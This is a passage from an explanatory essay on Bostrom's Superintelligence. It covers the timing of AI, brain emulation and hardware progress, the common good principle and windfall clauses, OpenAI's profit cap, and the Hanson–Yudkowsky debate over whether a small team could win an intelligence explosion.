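In these sums, AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom expected its risk to fall significantly over several decades, mainly because researchers would have longer to work on the control problem. People might also become better at cooperating and at thinking about distant risks. If nanotechnology came first and the AI risk fell to 20% in the meantime, the total risk would be 28%, lower than if AI were rushed. Letting nanotechnology come first is safer only if the AI risk falls below about 22%. If governments could hold back nanotechnology for long enough, delaying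 both would be better still, with a total risk of 20%.

People therefore can't use the principle to decide whether to hurry AI until they have estimated how quickly safety work reduces its risk and how soon the other dangers will arrive. Bostrom thought the case against a very early superintelligence was strong because most of the best ideas about control were less than about ten years old in 2014.

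### Would brain emulation be a safer first step?

The same arithmetic applies to whole brain emulation. Developing emulation first adds a second dangerous transition, because people or their emulations will still want to build AI later, whereas AI would make emulation obsolete for most purposes. Suppose emulation carries a 10% risk but reduces the later AI risk from 30% to 20%. The total risk is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%, slightly lower than the 30% from building AI first.

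The risk from AI might fall because emulations could work on the control problem very quickly. Bostrom imagines a careful team with a six-month lead whose emulations think 100,000 times faster than people (p. 244). They would have the equivalent of 50,000 years to work before a competitor appeared. Emulations would also be closer to an AI in speed and number than ordinary humans are, which might make it easier for them to control one.

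Bostrom was less sure that the first transition would be safe. People know the abilities of the human mind, but not how an emulated mind would respond to enhancement. An emulation might inherit human motives, but only if the copy were very accurate, and even a trustworthy person might behave differently when offered control of the world. He also saw no clear reason why emulation would lead to a slower takeoff (pp. 242–243).

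A technology coupling could overturn this calculation. Bostrom uses this term for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another, either as a necessary precursor or as an obvious next step (p. 237). Scanning and modelling brains might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organization without faithfully copying anyone's mind. He expects neuromorphic AI to be less safe than AI designed from scratch, because engineers can copy features they don't understand, and the result would not have human motives by default.

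Suppose neuromorphic AI carries a 40% risk. If a push for emulation has a probability *q* of producing neuromorphic AI instead, its total risk is 28% plus 12*q* percentage points. Once *q* exceeds one in six, the push is riskier than building ordinary AI at 30%.

Bostrom concluded that promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about humans controlling AI and not much worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition (p. 245). That person would also expect emulation and AI to arrive at similar times, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. He thought emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so money spent on it would matter mainly if AI was slow to arrive.

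### Why Bostrom did not want faster computers

Bostrom judged faster progress in hardware undesirable on balance, from the impersonal perspective (pp. 240–241). It would bring AI sooner and leave less time for the control problem. Better hardware can also make up for worse software, so it lowers the skill needed to write a seed AI. Developers with plenty of computing power may prefer brute-force methods, such as generating huge numbers of programs and keeping the best, and may then understand the result less well than a carefully designed system.

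Rapid hardware progress also makes a hardware overhang more likely. Suppose programmers find the right design six years after computers first become able to run it. They will have four times the computing power it needs if computing power doubles every three years, and 64 times if it doubles every year. A bigger overhang means a faster takeoff and less time to correct mistakes. It also makes a dangerous system harder to contain, because the system needs to seize fewer processors. One possible advantage of a fast takeoff is that it makes a singleton more likely, and a singleton could prevent later wars and races.

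Bostrom adds that an overhang would "level the playing field between big and small projects" (p. 241). Large projects can afford more powerful computers, but this advantage matters less when ordinary computers are good enough. He thinks this could make the transition more dangerous if big projects are more likely than small ones to control what they build and to pursue morally acceptable aims.

The claim about levelling holds at the start of a takeoff, but less well afterward. Suppose a small team can spend $1 million on computing, a large one can spend $1 billion, and the successful design needs $100 million of it. Only the large project can run the design. If prices fall a hundredfold before anyone finds it, both can run it, but the large project can run a thousand copies for each one the small team runs. Cheap hardware therefore helps the small team win mainly if it finds the design first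 and finishes its takeoff before a richer rival catches up. An overhang makes a takeoff that fast more likely.

Bostrom's claim about danger is conditional, and he doesn't defend the condition in the main text. Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 27* left out his "if" and described small projects as less likely to be safety-conscious. His own distinction between builders and sponsors shows why a project's budget is a poor guide to its aims. His endnote on the uneven competence of small projects also gives a reason why one of them might be the best at control. His race model provides a better argument for the danger. In that model, more competitors and smaller gaps in capability usually lead to less care, and cheap hardware could both add competitors and narrow the gaps.

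So far, better hardware has not put small teams in the lead, and the leading developers of 2026 spend billions of dollars on computing. But Nielsen observes that tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform a frontier system a few years after its release. This delayed catch-up would become more worrying if an old system's abilities were enough to start a takeoff.

In 2014 Bostrom saw little prospect of influencing the rate of hardware progress, and advised people to work on other things. Governments have since gained some influence over who gets the hardware. Nielsen describes the Dutch company ASML's near-monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips, which American officials have used since 2018 to restrict sales to China. He thinks copying the technology might take well over a decade. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial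 Intelligence*, argue that chips suit regulation because they are easier to detect than data or algorithms and come from a concentrated supply chain. Such controls can hold back a country or company that needs many chips, but they would do little against a team that needed only a few, and an overhang makes such a team more likely.

Bostrom granted that hardware had done good by making the Internet possible, but thought existing hardware was already good enough for most tools that help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei replied that people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines, and would have been wrong.

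### What people alive now stand to gain

The advice changes if we count only people who already exist or who will exist regardless of our choices. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and says it favours speed (pp. 245–246). Almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century. A superintelligence that went well could probably extend their lives indefinitely, so they would lose a great deal if it arrived after they died. On this view, faster hardware and faster brain emulation are probably good even if they increase existential risk.

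The two perspectives can lead to different conclusions from the same facts. Suppose superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe now and a 20% risk in ten years, and leave other existential risks aside.

| Whose chance of a good outcome | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 70% | 80% |
| A person with a 1% chance of dying each year | 70% | 72% |
| A person with a 3% chance of dying each year | 70% | 59% |

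Humanity should wait. The first person gains slightly from waiting and the second loses heavily. Another year's delay is worthwhile for a person as long as the proportional increase in the chance of success exceeds that person's chance of dying during the year. Grace pointed out that people who take this view should become cautious again once another technology gives them a reasonable chance of a much longer life, because they would then lose more in a catastrophe.

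Bostrom (2026) returned to the question in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His models allow for progress in safety, differences in quality of life, and the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. They suggest that existing people should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an even earlier date. In many cases the best plan is to move quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause at that point makes sense if safety work goes fastest once there is a nearly finished system to study.

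The paper doesn't withdraw the 2014 argument. In the accompanying online post, Bostrom said he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too but had left it for future work, which might never get done. He told a reader he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as a possible part of a more complicated ethics. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, still read the paper as a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent". A reader who ignores the paper's restriction to the person-affecting view could easily take it as general advice, and companies that want to move fast have an incentive to do so.

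Bostrom had already worried in 2014 about what happens to strategic advice once it is public (pp. 238–240). He describes an argument from the writings of the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler for starting dangerous research early. On this argument, people will prepare for the danger only once a large research effort makes them take it seriously. An early effort starts from less advanced technology and so takes longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. Bostrom doesn't endorse such reasoning. It treats the public as something to manipulate, and if everyone did this, nobody could trust what others said.

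### Choosing what to slow down and what to speed up

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, his review of the book, Brundage (2015) found the principle hard to disagree with but thought Bostrom gave little insight into which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. His complaint in the reading group that "AI" is not a single thing suggests one improvement. Funders could favour kinds of AI whose behaviour engineers can check over kinds that are merely more powerful. Bostrom already assumes a similar distinction when he worries about brute-force methods.

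Sandberg's history of bans shows when slowing a technology down is realistic. None of the bans in the survey was completely effective, but bans can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, if few people want it, or if one body makes and enforces the decision. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and difficult engineering, and political pressure has limited their spread. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them on the battlefield. Human cloning has stayed rare because there is little demand for it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or want it badly. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed because code is easy to copy.

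Frontier AI needs large, visible data centres, which makes it easier to regulate, but demand from many companies and states makes regulation harder. If a small team could build a superintelligence on modest hardware, nearly all of Sandberg's conditions for failure would hold.

He therefore puts more hope in speeding up protective technologies. Solar power became competitive partly because governments and companies kept investing while it was expensive, and the price of a panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price to about a ninth. Protective research also needs less agreement than holding back a dangerous technology. If twenty groups can each release something dangerous and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The same arithmetic makes a useful safety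 technology more likely to be developed, since one willing funder may be enough. But a method of controlling AI, once invented, protects people only if the team that finishes first uses it.

A government that wants to speed up the right technologies also has to recognize them, and experts have badly misjudged which ones matter. Soviet military censors thought Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar was unimportant and let him publish it. American engineers then used it for stealth aircraft. Sandberg expects predictions to be least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which include AI.

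Nielsen doubts that "safe" or "defensive" technology is a well-defined category. Many analysts thought Reagan's missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely by weakening Soviet retaliation. Even a vaccine could be part of an attack if a country withheld it from its enemies. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments influence people's thoughts. He finds that informed people disagree about whether the same technology is "obviously" safe or "obviously" dangerous, so he wants independent reviewers to reassess such judgments regularly.

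AI safety research raises the same problem. Sandberg says the application to AI is very clear, because people need a way to make powerful AI safe before they build it, and many safety researchers want their field to move faster than work on capabilities. But Nielsen and others argue that some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. AI companies often say that they must build better systems to learn how to align them, or give them goals that match people's interests. Nielsen agrees, but thinks that building such systems may still make the world less stable. This is a technology coupling, which makes it harder to speed up safety without also speeding up capability.

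Markets do not correct this automatically. Nielsen observes that they make products safer when the buyer suffers an obvious harm. After three crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets work much less well when the harm falls on other people or comes much later. Superintelligence could harm everyone, and after a decisive failure there might be no chance to build a safer version.

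Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, are more optimistic. They say the strategy requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing relative to others, and they find both sometimes possible. They think it can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology, and consider it especially promising for AI and synthetic biology. Their main precedent is low-emission energy, which is replacing fossil fuels after more than a century of fossil fuel use. Protective work could similarly catch up with AI if the damage accumulates slowly, but a fast takeoff may leave no time for a late start.

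Two proposals from 2026 apply the idea within AI development. Forethought's international project would build a large lead and then spend part of it on a pause for safety work, much like Bostrom's plan of hurrying first and waiting later. Both plans depend on someone choosing to stop at the right moment. Fudenberg and Koh use a model of two firms to examine how faster safety research could affect the race. In the example given earlier, both firms do better by racing unless the chance of disaster is at least about 5% a year. If safety research moved at 80% of the maximum speed instead of half, that threshold would fall to 2%. Faster safety research thus gives firms a stronger reason to slow down together, though each may still be tempted to pull ahead.

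## What does the common good principle ask of a developer?

In chapter 14, Bostrom proposes the common good principle (p. 254). It would require developers to build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to make sure that it serves "widely shared ethical ideals". Firms would have less reason to race each other under such a norm, because the winner would already have promised to share the benefits.

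The first half of the principle is about who gains. A company that kept all the gains for its shareholders would violate it, and so would a government that kept them for its own citizens. The second half is about what the system serves. A developer could send everyone a generous income and still violate this half by using a superintelligence to impose one religion's law on the whole world, because most people don't share that ideal.

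Bostrom doesn't say how widely people must share an ideal, or what a developer should do when two such ideals conflict. He thought a vague version of the principle was enough to start with, but that people would eventually have to turn it into specific requirements that others could verify. The word "only" is also less strict than it looks, because he says the principle allows commercial incentives. A firm may try to make money from superintelligence as long as it shares most of any truly enormous gain with everyone.

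The common good principle does not restrict who may build the system. A single company could satisfy it, while a joint project between many states could violate it by keeping the gains for its members.

### Why a norm and not a treaty?

Bostrom wanted people to start early because nobody in 2014 knew which project would reach superintelligence first (p. 253), so almost everyone stood to gain from a promise to share. He calls this uncertainty a veil of ignorance. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) explains that the phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls's veil is imaginary, but AI developers really don't know who will win.

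As the race nears its end, it becomes easier to predict who will win, and the likely winner has less selfish reason to share. Suppose ten equally matched projects compete for a prize of 100 units, and the value of wealth rises with its square root, so that four times as much wealth is worth only twice as much. An equal share of 10 units is worth about 3.16 to each project, while a one-in-ten chance of the whole prize is worth only 1, so everyone prefers to share. But once one project's chance of winning passes about 32%, it has a selfish reason to refuse, because competing is worth more to it than an equal share.

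A formal worldwide agreement would be easiest to justify at the start, but Bostrom thought it would be hard to set up before many more people took superintelligence seriously and could see how someone might build it. He also worried that formal collaboration would speed up AI development. A moral norm avoids both problems. Individuals and organizations could adopt it voluntarily, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties.

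### The case for sharing widely

Bostrom's moral argument is about fairness (p. 250). Anyone who builds a superintelligence endangers everyone on the planet, including people who never agreed to it, so everyone should get at least part of the gain. The argument doesn't require a belief in equality, since someone who sees nothing wrong with large fortunes can still object to risking other people's lives. He adds that collaboration between projects also seems likely to produce more total good.

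Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would be exposed to the danger like everyone else. They suggest a general rule that people who impose risks on others should consider compensating them in advance when they could not do so afterwards, for instance because the victims would be dead.

The 2018 paper calls for a share of the benefits "commensurate" with the risk, so the size of the share matters. If building superintelligence carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, paying each survivor $1,000 would not be enough, because few people would knowingly accept that risk for that sum.

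Bostrom also argues that sharing is in the developers' own interest. Rivals have less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence if they all benefit from any project's success, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model. A project that could prove its commitment to sharing would probably attract more supporters and make fewer enemies.

His other prudential argument rests on how much there is to share. The observable universe has more galaxies than there are people alive today, and all but ours appear to be uninhabited. He writes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion. Both offers are worth one galaxy on average, but a person has little use for more than one.

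This argument makes the timing problem less serious. If a project's leaders would be as happy with one galaxy as with a billion, they should prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a 90% chance of winning everything. A frontrunner with such leaders would lose almost nothing by sharing, but the leaders' wants may not be that limited.

### Who might want more than a fair share?

Bostrom gives several reasons why they might not be (pp. 250–251). Many people care about rank, and if several of them each want to be the richest person in the world, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

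Money might also buy things it can't buy now. A billionaire today doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire. But if people could exist as software, a thousand times more computing power might let someone live a life that felt a thousand times longer, and money might buy greater mental ability too. Bostrom notes, however, that a life in which each moment builds on earlier ones needs its computations to happen in sequence, and physics limits how many such computations any amount of wealth can buy. He also thinks most people would choose 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000 years.

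Under some ethical theories, the value of resources has no limit. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible would value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one, because they could hold a billion times as many lives. This person would have no reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same expected value. An altruist of this kind who ran a leading project might therefore be less willing to share control of the future than a selfish person with ordinary tastes. Both would still benefit if a promise to share made the race safer.

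The 2018 paper argues that a very rich world could provide for everyone even if people cared only a little about others. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of it would provide everyone with $40,000 a year. An extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its output. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the most important thing in such a world is to ensure that the share that goes to everyone isn't zero. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

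They apply the same reasoning to ideals. In one example, a planner cares mostly about people who want cheap meat but also cares slightly about animals. As the economy grows, the planner will eventually discourage factory farming because the sacrifice has become trivial. This makes the second half of Bostrom's principle easier to satisfy where ideals conflict only over money. Wealth doesn't help when people want incompatible things, such as different religious laws for the same society.

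A small guaranteed share would still allow one company to own nearly everything else. Bostrom and colleagues therefore list a separate goal of avoiding unnecessary concentrations of wealth and power.

### How the windfall clause would work

Bostrom's main example of how a firm could honour the principle is a windfall clause (p. 254). The firm would promise that profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps $1 trillion a year, would go to its shareholders and other claimants as usual. Profits above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, either equally or according to some other universal moral standard.

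If a firm with this ceiling earned $1.5 trillion, its owners would keep $1 trillion. The remaining $500 billion, divided among eight billion people, would give each about $62. A profit of $10 trillion would give each $1,125. The clause therefore makes most people rich only if the firm's profits are far larger than any in history.

He suggests a similar rule for states. If one state's output exceeded some very high fraction of the world total, such as 90%, it would share the excess equally among everyone. If world output were $100 trillion and a state with 4% of the population produced 95% of it, the excess would be $5 trillion, or $625 for each person in the world. After sharing it, the state's citizens would still have about 220 times as much output per person as everyone else. Like the rule for firms, this rule would help the poor much only if the world economy were far larger.

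O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a legal proposal in *The Windfall Clause*, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Bostrom's institute. They replaced the single ceiling with brackets like those of an income tax, based on a firm's profits as a share of world output. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. The rates were only illustrative.

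The next table applies both versions to a world with eight billion people and an output of $268 trillion, a forecast for 2060 that the report uses.

| Annual profit | Total shared under Bostrom's clause | Per person | Total shared under the 2020 brackets | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $62 | $12 billion | $1.54 |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $500 | $488 billion | $61 |
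| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $6,125 | $16.4 trillion | $2,056 |

Bostrom's version is more generous, but it takes every dollar above the ceiling, so the owners gain nothing by earning more. They might spend wastefully or leave useful products undeveloped. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted higher profits to always leave a firm better off. They also tied the brackets to world output because a fixed sum that looks like a windfall now could be modest in a much larger economy.

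The payments would start small, at about the rate large American companies already give to charity. A firm that had been paying for years would find it harder to argue later that it never meant the promise seriously. When the report appeared, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits would have required any payment. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, and the researchers found no firm in history whose profits had reached 1%.

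### Cheap to promise, hard to collect

Bostrom thought that signing would cost a firm almost nothing, because any particular firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost for a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and so of owing $488 billion a year. Discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the cost at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donation of 2015.

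This also matters legally because directors have a duty to their shareholders. The report argues that American courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when it is signed. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made over $5.3 billion from the options, but they were probably reasonable pay when they were granted.

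The same arithmetic gives a firm reason to sign early. If its chance of a windfall rose to 50% and payments were to start immediately, the promise would cost about $2.4 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much. Few boards would sign at that price, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues warned that "the clock is ticking".

The low cost has a drawback. A firm is most willing to sign when it thinks it won't win, so signing suggests that it doubts its prospects. Investors might also prefer competitors that hadn't promised away any profits, so the clause could help less generous firms. The report suggests letting signatories raise money through new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits, but concedes that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid bad incentives.

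Enforcement is harder still. A company that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It could outspend anyone who sued it, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company, and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These remedies depend on working courts, and they acknowledge that the rule of law might not survive such a concentration of power. If one project had gained a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, nobody could force it to pay.

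The report gives a historical example of how politics can stop a company from sharing its profits. The mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo while the Americans were developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

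The clause also covers only half of the principle, because it commits a firm to share money but not control over the AI, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. A firm could therefore pay in full and still use its system for purposes most people reject.

### Where the wording went

Several organizations later adopted similar language. The closest match is the last of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came from a conference in California. It is also called "Common Good", but it reverses the order of Bostrom's two halves and adds a contrast with benefiting a single state or organization. The institute doesn't credit Bostrom beside the list, but it probably borrowed from him, since the two principles share a name and eight consecutive words.

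OpenAI used some of this language before the conference. Fortune (2026) found that the mission statements in its filings for 2016 and 2017 promised to distribute the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly" as possible. OpenAI's 2018 charter keeps the idea of broad benefit but drops the word "evenly". The charter applies to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a lower threshold than Bostrom's superintelligence. It doesn't mention Bostrom either, and a promise to benefit humanity is too common to show where OpenAI got it.

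| Text | Who should benefit | Which ideals |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | "all of humanity" | "widely shared ethical ideals" |
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | "all humanity rather than one state or organization" | "widely shared ethical ideals" |
| OpenAI, 2018 | "all of humanity" | No equivalent phrase |
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2018 | Everyone alive at the transition, or whom it could harm | A wide range of values that cost little to satisfy |
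| O’Keefe and colleagues, 2020 | Everyone, through donated profits | Left open for discussion |

The last two have a documented connection to the book. Bostrom co-wrote the policy paper, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite page 254 of *Superintelligence* when they discuss sharing profits for the common good. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry also credits Bostrom with first proposing the clause.

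The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) repeats the Asilomar common good principle word for word. Repeating the principle doesn't oblige any company to share its profits, and Bostrom planned to make the norm more precise before turning it into law.

Under the 2017 principle, developers should have the right purpose. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until there was strong public support.

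### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap?

OpenAI came close to adopting a windfall clause. When it created a profit-making company in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, the nonprofit that controlled the company had a right to all profits above the caps. The nonprofit did not have to share this money out equally, but its charitable purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefited everyone. The campaign's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which contrast this purpose with "the private gain of any person".

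The cap disappeared in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of them. Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how successful the company becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total, leaving aside the small stake the nonprofit held before. If the company paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the old arrangement and $312 billion under the new one. If it paid out $5 trillion, the figures would be $4 trillion and $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gains from the change in ordinary circumstances, but loses most when payouts are very large, which is the case Bostrom's clause was meant for.

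OpenAI kept some of its other promises. The campaign's comparison lists the charter as still in force, including a commitment to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is careful, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first. But the nonprofit lost its role of governing any AGI the company developed. Not For Private Gain (2026) also reports that OpenAI made concessions to regulators, including Delaware's attorney general. In decisions about safety and security, directors must now consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

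OpenAI's language has also become less binding. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* compares the company's charter with the principles it issued in 2026. OpenAI repeatedly committed itself to particular actions in the charter, but the newer document includes more suggestions for others, such as that governments consider new economic structures.

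### Everyone agrees until someone is ahead

One commenter in the reading group's discussion, *Superintelligence 28*, predicted that everyone would support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage. The leader would then be unlikely to share, especially with competitors or enemies. The commenter thought the only hope was to start collaborating early, and so closely that no party could cheat its way to domination.

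Bostrom replies in the book that if people establish early that the potential of superintelligence belongs to everyone, the norm has more time to take root (p. 254). Breaking it would then do a leader more harm, because employees, customers and governments would have come to expect the leader to share. He doesn't claim that this would be enough, and describes the windfall clause as valuable "insofar as the commitments could be trusted".

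OpenAI's history supports the objection in one respect. The company promised to limit its investors' returns when it was far from any windfall, then dropped the limit six years later, as investors were betting that it would become enormously valuable. It did so well before it was close to the trillion-dollar profits Bostrom had in mind, when the promise would have been hardest to keep.

What survived of OpenAI's commitments suggests that a norm might take hold more easily when it is written into legal documents. OpenAI had put its purpose in the founding documents of a charity, which gave state officials grounds to intervene and critics a commitment to hold it to. They didn't save the profit cap, but the officials secured a binding rule about safety decisions. Officials and critics would have had much less to work with if the company had only endorsed the Asilomar principles.

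## What did other writers of the period assume about the builder?

Writers who discussed superintelligence between about 2008 and 2016 disagreed about whether anyone would know who was building it. People would have to know this to hold the developer to a promise. Some writers expected a government to run the winning project, and others expected a few rival groups that kept their methods secret. One thought progress would come from too many people for any single group to win.

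### Hanson's test of the small-team scenario

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The institute later collected them in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so fast that it surpasses everyone else.

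Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that can each be used to improve the others. It spends millions on repeated rounds of improvement, keeps its main advances to itself, and plans to reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that he would distrust any UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in the plan would not talk that way.

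Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing. The team had a head start on the century's most powerful invention and was deliberately using its tools to make better ones, but it didn't take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

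Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He granted that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he couldn't recall one that had done it by rapidly improving its own tools.

This is only one case, and Engelbart's tools differed from a seed AI. They made his staff more productive, but the staff still had to think of every improvement. Yudkowsky put most weight on this kind of difference. He thought the outcome depended on how fast a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work, and on how much each win helps it win again. In his view, this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

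Hanson's conclusion also combines the question of whether a few people could win with the question of whether a few AIs could. He was replying to people who feared "a small team of AI minds". A company with thousands of engineers could build the single AI that outruns everyone, and a lone programmer could make a discovery that quickly spreads to the whole industry. Engelbart's failure is evidence against a few people winning by their own efforts, but weaker evidence against a few machines doing so.

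In a later post, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor leads the rest. The gap widens if competitors have very different resources or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors follow common standards, or if they buy inputs from one another. With more competitors, the best one exceeds the second best by less, which agrees with the calculation in Bostrom's endnote on the size of a winner's lead. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily by then, and he found this encouraging.

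Hanson therefore advises anyone who fears that one competitor will dominate the next big innovation to encourage whatever narrows the gap between competitors. Bostrom's suggestion of isolating a project's scientists would do the opposite, since it is meant to stop leaks. In the race models, however, competitors usually take more risks when the gap is smaller, so measures that make domination less likely could make an accident more likely.

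### Yudkowsky's few secretive projects

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sets out the same disagreement more systematically. He asks how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes to itself, and compares this to the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in December 1942. Each neutron in that reaction led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released with a delay. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same multiplication on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. He warns that this is only an illustration, since uranium isn't intelligent.

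The rate of return largely determines whether it matters who the builder is. In Yudkowsky's example, the leading project is seven days ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubled once a year, that lead would make the leader about 1% more capable than its rival. If it doubled every day, the leader would be 128 times as capable and could shut the rival down.

Yudkowsky describes two extremes. In the local one, a relatively small number of leading projects publish little or none of their work, for the same reasons that hedge funds guard their methods. Their designs differ too much for them to borrow easily from one another, and the winner succeeds through a basic improvement that no other project has. In the global extreme, a great many projects trade improvements, and most of each system's progress comes from academic research or the wider economy. Few innovations stay secret, because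 selling them is more profitable than keeping them.

He leaned towards the local extreme, mostly because he expected returns to be large. But he had seen from the rise of open-source chess programs that shared code can speed up a field, and he no longer considered the global extreme completely unthinkable.

Yudkowsky writes about a small number of projects, but each could have many people, and he doesn't give a headcount or a budget. According to a footnote, the smartest researchers have the advantage if better algorithms matter much more than better hardware, while whoever has the most computing power has the advantage if hardware matters more. A small group could lead in the first case, but would probably need a rich sponsor in the second.

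He is clearer about strategy. If one project will win, it must work hard enough on what he calls Friendly AI, a system whose goals suit human beings. He thinks this work has a threshold, just as dialling nine tenths of a phone number correctly doesn't connect you to someone nine tenths similar to the person you want, so being slightly safer than the runner-up is not much use. In the global case, partial success would still have value. One Friendly AI among a million cooperating systems might secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes, which he considers quite a lot.

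Yudkowsky also thought the outcome might be close enough that policy could decide it. People could then create a "nice" project with enough of a lead in funding, computing and researchers that it could later become a singleton. The lead would have to be large, because safety would slow the project down. A careful team might require its AI to prove that each change to itself was correct, which the AI could do only after becoming good at computer science. Less careful competitors could let their systems start rewriting themselves earlier.

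### Would the builder notice?

Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion might start well before a machine could match humans at everything. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying enormous numbers of organisms. Human engineers are much cleverer but try far fewer designs. Neither computer scientists nor the AI programs of the time had set off an explosion, but an AI somewhere between natural selection and a computer scientist still might, since it would be cleverer than the first and try more designs than the second.

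Researchers constantly push this frontier forward by running programs that search more designs than before, or search them more cleverly. Yudkowsky suggests estimating the danger with a rule such as Laplace's, under which something that has failed to happen in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. If 20 crossings of the frontier had been harmless, the next would carry a risk of about 4.5%, and the next 20 together about 49%. The figure of 20 is illustrative, but the example shows how he could think any particular experiment was probably safe and still worry about the following decades.

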